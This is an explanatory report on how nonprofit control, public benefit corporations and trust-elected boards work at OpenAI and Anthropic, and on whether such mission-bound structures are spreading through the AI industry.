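# Whether nonprofit control and other mission-bound company structures spread through the AI industry

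## What these structures are and what it would mean for them to become a norm

Most AI developers answer to their investors, as companies in other industries do. Two of the best-known have changed that arrangement. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, a nonprofit foundation still controls the business that grew out of it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has given a trust the power to elect a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Other developers have written a public mission into their charters but still let investors choose the directors. These structures differ greatly in law, though people often speak of them as a single model. Whether "the model" is spreading therefore depends on which structure is meant.

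### The ordinary company

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, a board manages the company or directs the people who do. Another section provides for an annual meeting at which shareholders elect the board. Directors hire and fire the chief executive and oversee long-term plans. They owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

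Under the "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it later proves unwise. A board that wants to delay a risky product can usually do so by arguing that a disaster would be bad for business. But directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only as far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

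Scholars disagree about how strict that limit is. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's account of its own structure, focuses instead on the practical point that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Shareholders can therefore vote out a director at the next election even if the director acted within the law.

### Nonprofits, PBCs, trusts and share classes

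A nonprofit may make a profit but must spend it on its purpose rather than pay it out to private owners. OpenAI was solely a nonprofit until it set up a for-profit business in 2019. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board typically picks its own successors. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) describe two drawbacks of having no shareholders in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. The organisation cannot sell shares to raise the very large sums that AI development takes, and no outsider can vote out a board that strays from its purpose.

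A public benefit corporation, or PBC, has shareholders like an ordinary corporation, but its directors have different duties. Delaware created the form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more specific public benefits in its charter. Its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and the public benefit named in its charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

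Other states have similar forms, generally called "benefit corporations", which people often confuse with "B Corps". The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University's law school, describes a benefit corporation as a legal type of company and a certified B Corp as any business that has passed an assessment by B Lab, a private nonprofit.

A Delaware ruling from July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how the balancing duty works in practice. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash after failing to raise equity. Two existing lenders offered a rescue that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round in 2021. Full conversion would have raised their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that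 approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a better one. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must follow a process reasonably designed to get shareholders the best price, a standard known as *Revlon*. The judge held that this standard cannot govern PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other things, and dismissed the suit.

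PBC status makes a legal difference, and a considerable one when a company is sold, because it gives directors more latitude. Cooley points out that the MPower directors won because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged a failure to weigh the other interests. Nobody had to show that the committee had weighed the students' interests. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", whether or not the board cares about its mission.

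In a trust, trustees hold property on behalf of others, usually named people. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a stated aim instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust whose aim mirrors the company's own mission. The three were among the lawyers who designed the LTBT.

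A share class is a set of shares with its own rights. *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit* (Kelly, 2025) gives the example of the New York Times, which has two classes so that the public can trade one while the other protects the newspaper's mission.

A company can use share classes to separate voting rights from economic rights. Voting rights give power over decisions, above all over who sits on the board, while economic rights give a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both separate these rights, ownership percentages don't show who controls either company. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the equity when OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, but a special class of shares lets it appoint every director. Anthropic's trustees elect directors through shares that carry almost no financial claim.

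### From ordinary company to pure nonprofit

These parts combine into a scale, which runs here from the loosest commitment to the tightest.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | Standing of the mission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | None needed | Most companies |
| Company with a stated mission | Shareholders | A public declaration; directors' duties stay the same | Google |
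| PBC | Shareholders | Directors must balance it against profit | MPower Financing |
| PBC with a trust that elects directors | The trust elects some or most, investors the rest | The same duty, and some directors owe their seats to trustees | Anthropic |
| Company whose whole board a nonprofit appoints | The nonprofit | The appointing body exists to pursue it | OpenAI's business |
| Pure nonprofit | Usually the existing board | The organisation's only purpose | OpenAI from 2015 to 2019 |

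On the steps down to and including the plain PBC, investors choose every director, so the mission depends on people they can replace. On the steps below it, someone else chooses at least some of the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this difference the most important. They think a benefit corporation relies on statements of purpose, duties and disclosure, which do little to stop a company that uses public benefit as a pretext. When reports suggested that OpenAI might drop nonprofit control and become a PBC, they called the new status a "fig leaf". Kelly, who has long argued for new forms of business ownership, thinks better of the PBC because it breaks with the idea that a company exists to maximise its investors' gains. But she regards it as a first step and considers it essential that the mission's stewards hold a majority of board seats. Both accounts treat the power to choose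 directors as central, and they disagree mostly about how much a change of stated purpose is worth by itself.

The table doesn't show how easily a company can undo each arrangement. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to enter or leave PBC status without the supermajority shareholder vote that the law used to require. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. A structure may therefore sit low in the table and still depend on investors' willingness to keep it.

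Strictly, a company is "nonprofit-controlled" if a nonprofit organisation can appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI's business fits this definition, but Anthropic does not quite, because its control body is a purpose trust. McDonnell and Rozenshtein loosely describe both companies as having "a nonprofit entity in ultimate control". "Mission-bound" is a much wider term that covers every company with a public purpose in its charter, whoever picks the board. This wider group includes benefit corporations, of which the Grunin Center could confirm close to 7,000 across all industries in the 13 American jurisdictions with checkable records. Delaware, probably one of the main hubs, is not among the 13.

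### The reason founders gave

Anthropic's case for its trust rests on externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Pollution is the standard example. Anthropic reasons that customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent because they can demand better terms from the company, while the general public has no contract to negotiate. The larger the effects on people outside any contract, the worse a board that answers only to shareholders will serve them. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large effects of this kind, including enormous benefits as well as national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole. It argues that law and social norms have not caught up.

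Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough to deal with this. The form lets directors consider the public but gives them no reason to fear the consequences if they don't. Anthropic therefore set up the trust, which it calls in effect "a different kind of stockholder". It expects the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy, where it sees little conflict between profit and public benefit, and to focus on extreme cases, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check a new model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market.

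McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that government regulation alone can deal with the externalities, because regulators know less than the companies, developers can move abroad, and states have military reasons of their own to push ahead. But they also identify a weakness in the founders' argument, which is that if the danger is to everyone, one careful company does little good while its rivals carry on as before. A structure that only one or two developers adopt may improve those developers but leave the public almost as exposed. The founders' own reasoning therefore implies that much of the benefit depends on whether other companies follow.

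### Four tests for a norm

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one organisation to others over time. It can make organisations similar, but similarity does not prove that diffusion occurred. Boxenbaum's review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* observes that many empirical studies reversed this relationship and treated similarity as the cause of diffusion. Two AI companies with similar charters may have copied one another, or they may have solved the same problem in the same way independently.

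A practice can spread without becoming a norm. A way of organising control is a governance norm when people expect companies to follow it or explain why they don't. Four tests help to tell whether such a norm exists.

The first sign of a norm would be adoption by new companies, since their founders are free to choose any form. The second would be that companies keep the structure when it puts them at a disadvantage, for example in a funding round or a sale. Keeping the structure is stronger evidence of a norm when it is easy to abandon. A public benefit corporation can drop its status fairly easily, so a decision to keep it under pressure is informative. Where a nonprofit or trust can veto its own removal, the structure may survive only because the company can't remove it.

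The third test is whether people expect a company without the structure to explain why it lacks one. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how, once a norm has settled, organisations without the expected structure can be accused of negligence or irrationality. These accusations cost them money. The paper's example is a large employer with no medical facilities for its workers, which insurers and courts come to regard as careless. In AI governance, the adopters have so far done much of the explaining, a sign that the ordinary company form is still the norm. Anthropic, for example, published a long justification of its trust and added that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

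The last test is whether laws, official standards or the terms of public contracts include these structures, and whether they permit, reward or require them. Delaware's PBC statute permits companies to become PBCs but does not reward or require it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss stronger rules, including lighter regulation for companies with approved governance and, at the extreme, a law that allows only those companies to develop AI.

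Each of the four tests needs to be applied separately to the legal label and to control by a body that does not answer to investors, because the PBC label could pass all four even if such control passes none.

### Three routes by which organisations come to resemble each other

The standard account of why organisations in the same field grow alike is *The iron cage revisited: institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, published in 1983 and later reprinted (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000). The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main drivers of this convergence, and that they produced it by three routes.

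"Coercive" pressure comes from organisations a company depends on and from society's expectations. The definition, reproduced in the lecture slides *(New) institutional analysis*, covers both formal and informal pressure, so it includes a funder's displeasure as well as a statute. "Mimetic" pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that has unclear goals or poorly understands its own technology may copy others that seem to be doing well. "Normative" pressure works through the professions, because people with the same training and credentials carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

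One organisation can face all three pressures. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, New York's public television station, in the 1980s. WNET relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had a reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also subject to the copying and professional habits that make organisations alike. In the AI industry, the likely sources of these pressures are investors and regulators, founders who cannot yet know which structure works, and the fairly small group of lawyers who draft these arrangements.

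Powell's lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2023), given forty years after the theory was published, says that the three routes to similarity matter where competition and selection by performance are less intense. Where both are intense, organisations in the same niche become similar anyway. AI developers compete hard for capital and staff, so if a structure scares off investors, companies that have it may shrink or abandon it, whatever people think of its merits. But nobody can measure whether a trust has prevented a catastrophe, and that leaves room for imitation. Powell also asks what happens when the three pressures conflict. That could happen here, because funders may push towards the ordinary company while lawyers or public opinion push away from it. The theory explains why organisations converge but not which form they converge on, so it is also consistent with an industry of ordinary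 companies.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, rules and goals, from what its people do all day. Organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders regard it as proper, and they gain trust and resources by doing so even if the structure doesn't help the work. Eventually the structure and the work conflict. The organisation could refuse the structure, follow it rigidly, admit that it is for show or promise to reform, but each of these has drawbacks. The stable solution is to keep the structure and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

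When an organisation's formal structure is decoupled from its actual work, the signs are vague goals, managers who avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony, and counts of activity in place of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but avoid information on cure rates, and schools produce students but play down measures of what they have learned. None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that people's confidence in such structures is "in no way fraudulent" and may even help them do good work.

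The PBC form leaves plenty of room for decoupling. The Delaware Code requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results itself. The company doesn't have to publish the report or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. A control body that can replace directors is harder to ignore, provided it uses that power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within about a week.

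## How OpenAI and Anthropic place control outside their ordinary investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a special class of stock that lets a body with a public mission choose directors. They differ in who runs that body, how many directors it chooses, whether it gains when the company does, and who could take its power away.

### OpenAI's capped profit, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's founders thought at first that a charity would be the best way to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) without pressure to make a profit. In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary to raise funds, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's "general partner", the entity with the legal power to run it. Investors bought a claim on future profits but no right to choose the board.

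OpenAI called this arrangement a "capped profit" because it limited how much investors could receive. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid out $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. A cap this high only matters if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples for later investors, but it did not publish them, and the Future of Life Institute describes the size of the cap as "not transparent".

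The cap on investors' returns determined who would receive the money from an extraordinary success, but it gave nobody power over decisions. The nonprofit exercised control through the general partner, and this control let the nonprofit's board dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 without asking the investors.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end both the nonprofit's control and the profit cap. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would give up control of it in exchange for equity and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to secure further investment. Opponents asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI still removed the cap.

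### OpenAI since October 2025

The October 2025 recapitalization turned the capped claims into ordinary shares of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Future of Life Institute estimates that the Foundation's stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the time, which implies a company value of about $500 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone.

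The Foundation traded a remote but unlimited claim for a nearer and smaller one. Suppose the caps on all outside claims had added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. At a company value of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing, because every dollar would have gone to investors and employees. A 26% stake in the same company is worth $130 billion. At a value of $5 trillion, the caps would have left $4 trillion for the nonprofit, while a 26% stake is worth $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount at a company value of about $1.35 trillion. This calculation ignores later share issues and the milestone shares. The original promise was that humanity would receive most of the gains if AI produced almost unimaginable wealth, but in that case the new structure gives the nonprofit much less than the old one would have.

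The Foundation now controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. This stock lets it appoint and replace every director. Bracy and Orson Aguilar, writing for a coalition critical of OpenAI, say in their opinion article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that Class N also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The company's articles of incorporation do not define that phrase.

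The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so selling new shares to investors cannot weaken that right. Suppose the company has 1,000 ordinary shares and the Foundation owns 260 of them. If the company issues 300 more to raise money, the Foundation will own 260 of 1,300, and its stake will fall from 26% to 20%. A second issue of the same size would reduce it to about 16%. The Foundation would still appoint every director after both issues.

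Bracy points out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake without losing control of the board. She considers this a risk investors should know about, because a body legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price would then run the company with none of its own money at stake. The same arrangement makes the design useful to a charity. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to work on health and on technical protection against AI risks, and it can sell shares to pay for this work without giving up control.

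The Foundation also houses OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation, including the company. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a model's release until it was satisfied that the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. OpenAI's committee sits one level higher, in the Foundation, which appoints the company's board.

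How much that extra level adds depends on who sits there. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was also a director of the company. Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, attended the company's board meetings as an observer. If the Foundation voted to remove the company's directors, most of its own board members would be removing themselves. The directors who sit on both boards also have to switch between a PBC director's duty to balance competing interests and a charity director's duty to put the mission first.

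Like most nonprofit boards, the Foundation's board fills its own vacancies, so the main outside check on it is the power that state attorneys general have over charities. The Foundation therefore has about as much control over the company as company law allows, but little independence from the company.

### Anthropic's charter and its trust

Anthropic was never a charity, but it has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2021, when its charter gave its public benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer who read copies of the filings, notes that all the later versions up to 2024 instead use "the long term benefit of humanity". Both phrases are broad enough to support most things an AI company might want to do, so the charter's wording alone constrains the board very little.

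The constraint was supposed to come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created a new class of stock for it, Class T, when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The number of directors the trust could elect rose over time and as Anthropic raised more money, and was due to reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and the gradual increase gave the company time to correct mistakes before the trust gained that majority.

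The trust reached that point in 2026, though sources differ on the month because some date the right to elect a majority of the board and others date its use. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the right to elect four of the seven directors to February. The trustees filled the fourth seat on 14 April, when Anthropic announced that they had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, one of their earlier choices, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

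That vacancy left a board of six, three of them elected by the trust. For about five months, the trust had a legal right to a majority but held only half the seats, and under the charter Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could normally have cast the deciding vote in a tie.

The trust has seats for five trustees. According to Zinner, the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, and trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October 2026 one seat was vacant. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says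 this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That fairly describes the four trustees' careers, but it leaves open how they would act in a crisis.

The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to a passage in the company's prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They work through the directors they elect and the advice they give. They also have a right to advance notice of certain major steps, which according to loops include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but the charter provisions that loops describes require only notice. On that reading,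 the trustees can stop a decision only if their four directors vote against it, or if they replace directors who won't.

### Five classes of shares

To prepare for its November 2026 Nasdaq listing, Anthropic rebuilt the rest of its voting system around the trust. In September it asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

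| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
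| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full |

OpenAI's Class N stock carries control, but Anthropic's Class N stock does not. The largest holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, Amazon and Google, are among the company's most important suppliers. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of Anthropic's equity after the listing and Google's at 13.4%, and neither stake carries a vote on general matters. If a holder sells Anthropic's Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain a vote.

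Class F is the unusual part. Founders who want to keep control of a listed company normally hold shares with a fixed number of votes each, often ten. Their grip loosens if the company issues enough new stock or if they sell their own. Class F has no fixed number of votes. If all the other shares entitled to vote on a general matter carry V votes between them, and Class F carries F votes, then F must be 50.1% of the total:

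F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V

When all other shares carry 10 billion votes, Class F carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the other votes rise to 11 billion, Class F rises to about 11.04 billion, and the founders' company still has 50.1% of the total. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in Anthropic's listing, a small portion of them from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). If all of those shares had been new, Class F would have gained about 1.132 billion votes that day, at no cost to the founders.

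The founders' votes are also almost independent of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own public-benefit fund. Those figures imply a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them but would not change the number of votes Class F carries.

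A majority of the founders decides how to vote Class F, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven members are enough. If no majority can agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a 70 to 30 split in Class A becomes the overall result. Public investors therefore decide general matters only when the founders cannot reach a majority. Class F loses its 50.1% once fewer than three of the founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Until then, the required majority shrinks with the membership, so if four founders left, two of the remaining three could control the Class F vote.

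The 50.1% is a share of the general vote and the trust's majority is a share of board seats, so the two can't be added together. The general vote fills three of the seven seats, and the founders' company can win all three by itself. The trust fills the other four through Class T. Zinner notes that one of those four also requires an additional approval, which would weaken the trust's majority if someone outside the trust gives it.

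Investors lost their reserved board seat in the new arrangement. Before the listing, according to loops, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Holders of common stock elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, lists the two Amodeis and one director still to be named as the choices of Class F and Class A together. Since Class F outvotes Class A, outside shareholders can no longer elect anyone without the founders' agreement. The prospectus states that buyers of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

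Only the trustees provide mission control from outside the business. The founders' company includes the chief executive and the president, and its members hold shares worth many billions of dollars. They may care about the mission as much as any trustee, and Anthropic considers them "distinctly equipped" to look after it. Legally, though, Class F resembles the way founders control other technology companies. A company that copied Class F without Class T would be free of its investors' control and accountable mainly to its own managers.

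### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this might make the trust meaningless. Anthropic had not published the thresholds or the trust's other terms, so outsiders could not tell how hard an override would be. Anthropic also had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

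In a paper reported on by Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter rank Anthropic's model above OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust, while OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power. Whether this power is a strength depends on which failure one fears more. It is a sensible precaution if a small group of unelected trustees might misjudge badly and ruin the company. But the trust exists for times when the public's interest and the shareholders' diverge, and shareholders would have the strongest reason to end it at those times.

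In the version of the company's charter in force shortly before the listing, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The power to dissolve the trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, loops infers, which was not public at the time. The trust also seemed to be a party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways. The public charter therefore gives an incomplete picture of how secure the trust is.

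As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, after the listing the founders can overrule the trust through Class F if the employees join them, because the founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself. Employees vote through Class E, which gives them a say only on a short list of matters like this one. Outside investors are much weaker than before, since Class A holders can never cast more than 49.9% of a general vote. The main threat to the trust's authority now comes from inside the company rather than from a large enough coalition of investors, as it did before the listing.

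Whether that makes the trust safer depends on how employees would behave. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a profitable model and the founders thought the delay unnecessary, employees might side with the trust, since many join Anthropic because of its stated mission. But they are also paid partly in stock and work for the founders every day. The one comparable case is discouraging, because the great majority of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the nonprofit board dismissed him in 2023. Employees would probably make it hard for a founder to abandon the mission openly, but do little to restrain founders who disagree with the trustees about what the mission requires.

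Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups of similar size once Class F lapses. Members will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

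Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its loss as well. If the share passed to someone who did not care about the mission, Anthropic would be an ordinary PBC, and the public benefit provisions in its charter would still bind the directors.

### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Foundation appoints every director | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' company can carry the vote for the other three |
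| Removal | The Foundation can replace any director; nobody can vote out the Foundation's own board | The trust can remove the directors it elects; trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors |
| Amendment | Needs the Foundation's agreement and, in practice, the acceptance of state attorneys general | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Money | The Foundation held about 26% of the equity in October 2025 | The trust's share pays nothing, and trustees have no financial interest |
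| Independence | Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025 | The trustees are a separate body from the company's board |

On paper OpenAI's design is stronger, but a majority of the board can dismiss a chief executive, so control over all the directors rather than four adds less than it seems to. The two designs differ more in how they could end. Delaware law generally forbids a company to take away the special rights of a class of stock without a vote of that class, which protects both OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T against a simple change to the charter. Anthropic added a way around that protection. OpenAI did not, so its investors would have to persuade the Foundation to surrender its power. OpenAI's own leadership proposed giving up control in December 2024, which shows that this is possible.

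Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, because they do not have to judge their own work as company directors and do not become richer when the share price rises. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so every $100 billion added to the company's value adds $26 billion to what the Foundation can eventually spend on its causes. This gives it a charitable reason to prefer growth, even when growth conflicts with caution. Anthropic has separated control of the company from charitable funding by placing its charitable shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, in a fund and giving the trust none.

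The separation is incomplete. Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The committee receives notice before the trustees choose a new trustee, which gives Amodei time to object to a candidate, though the notice does not give the committee a veto.

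Anthropic's safety committee is part of the company's board, an arrangement close to the one Fan and Nguyen recommend. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both of them. OpenAI's committee instead answers to the Foundation, which gives it a stronger formal position, but most of the Foundation's board members are also directors of the company.

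Anthropic's design is much easier for a founder to copy than OpenAI's. It required an existing company, a funding round in which investors accepted a new class of stock, and lawyers to write a trust agreement. Morley and colleagues have described its main parts publicly. The OpenAI Foundation has its powers because a charity owned the technology before any investor arrived and could not lawfully give it away. A new company that starts with investors has no such charity.

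## Which AI companies adopted these structures, dropped them or never used them

The outline of OpenAI's structure has been public since 2019 and the main parts of Anthropic's trust since 2023, so other founders have had time to copy either. Few AI companies are benefit corporations, and far fewer have control bodies. But OpenAI and Anthropic are so large that these structures look common when measured by money instead of by number of companies.

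### Counting the adopters

The broadest count of AI startups with these structures is nearly three years old. On 24 January 2024, The Information reported that only 4 of the 96 US-incorporated companies in its database of generative AI startups were nonprofits or benefit corporations. A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Information that most startups want to avoid anything that complicates raising money.

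That 4% is four of 96 companies, so one more or fewer would change it by about a percentage point. The article opens with OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which are presumably three of the four. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with a capped-profit business at the time, so probably no more than three of the 96 were benefit corporations. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status four months later.

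The analysis also grouped nonprofits with benefit corporations. It counted a startup whose whole board answers to a charity the same as one that had only written a public purpose into its charter, so the 4% figure can't show how many startups had a control body. It also gave a startup with ten employees the same weight as OpenAI.

Whether 4% is high depends on how common PBCs are elsewhere. Delaware offers no usable public list of its PBCs, but Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, matched records from the state's Division of Corporations to a database of more than 5 million Delaware entities. They found that 5,588 PBCs had been set up as corporations by the end of 2024, and another 513 as limited liability companies. Those 5,588 were roughly 1% of all corporations formed in Delaware since the state created the PBC in 2013. At that rate, a group of 96 startups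 would contain about one PBC. The Information's group probably contained three, which may mean that AI founders liked the form better than other founders did, but a difference of two companies is weak evidence.

The Delaware records don't show steady growth in new PBCs either. About 700 registered in 2020, the peak year, or 1.3% of new corporations. In 2023, as investment in generative AI took off, about 400 registered, or 1%. AI companies are too few to noticeably affect these totals, and the data end before Thinking Machines Lab launched as a PBC and before OpenAI converted. Still, AI companies took up the form after its popularity among new American businesses had peaked.

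Chen and Mezzanotti nevertheless describe the form as particularly prevalent among prominent AI startups. They name OpenAI and Anthropic, which together were worth more than $1.8 trillion in June 2026. The description is fair if prevalence is measured by value, but two examples are too few to show that many prominent startups have adopted the form.

Investment figures from before the AI boom are similar. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss (2026) cites a study by Dorff and colleagues that found 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds made about 50,000 investments in total in those years. The 707 investments equal about 1.4% of that total, but the PBC share of venture deals must have been somewhat lower because some of the 707 came from other types of investor.

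A lack of suitable laws probably doesn't stop founders from adopting these structures. The Grunin Center counts 41 states with a benefit corporation law in one place and 42 in another, and its list of eight states without one fits the higher figure. States have nearly stopped passing new laws of this kind. Legislators introduced only three bills on any kind of social enterprise in 2025, and the one that passed, in Indiana, created a status for businesses that employ people with barriers to work. Mississippi's benefit corporation bill failed for the ninth year running. The center can't yet tell whether the slowdown reflects a saturated market or fading interest, though only eight states are left to pass a benefit corporation law.

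Its total of nearly 7,000 benefit corporations in 13 jurisdictions may also overstate how many are still operating. Colorado accounts for 3,057 of them, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. Without the rest, the total would be below 5,000. Some registries don't show whether a company is still active, so the number of working businesses may be even lower.

The Future of Life Institute has compared the legal structures of eight of the largest developers as they stood after OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI and Anthropic were PBCs, each with a control body. xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of one.

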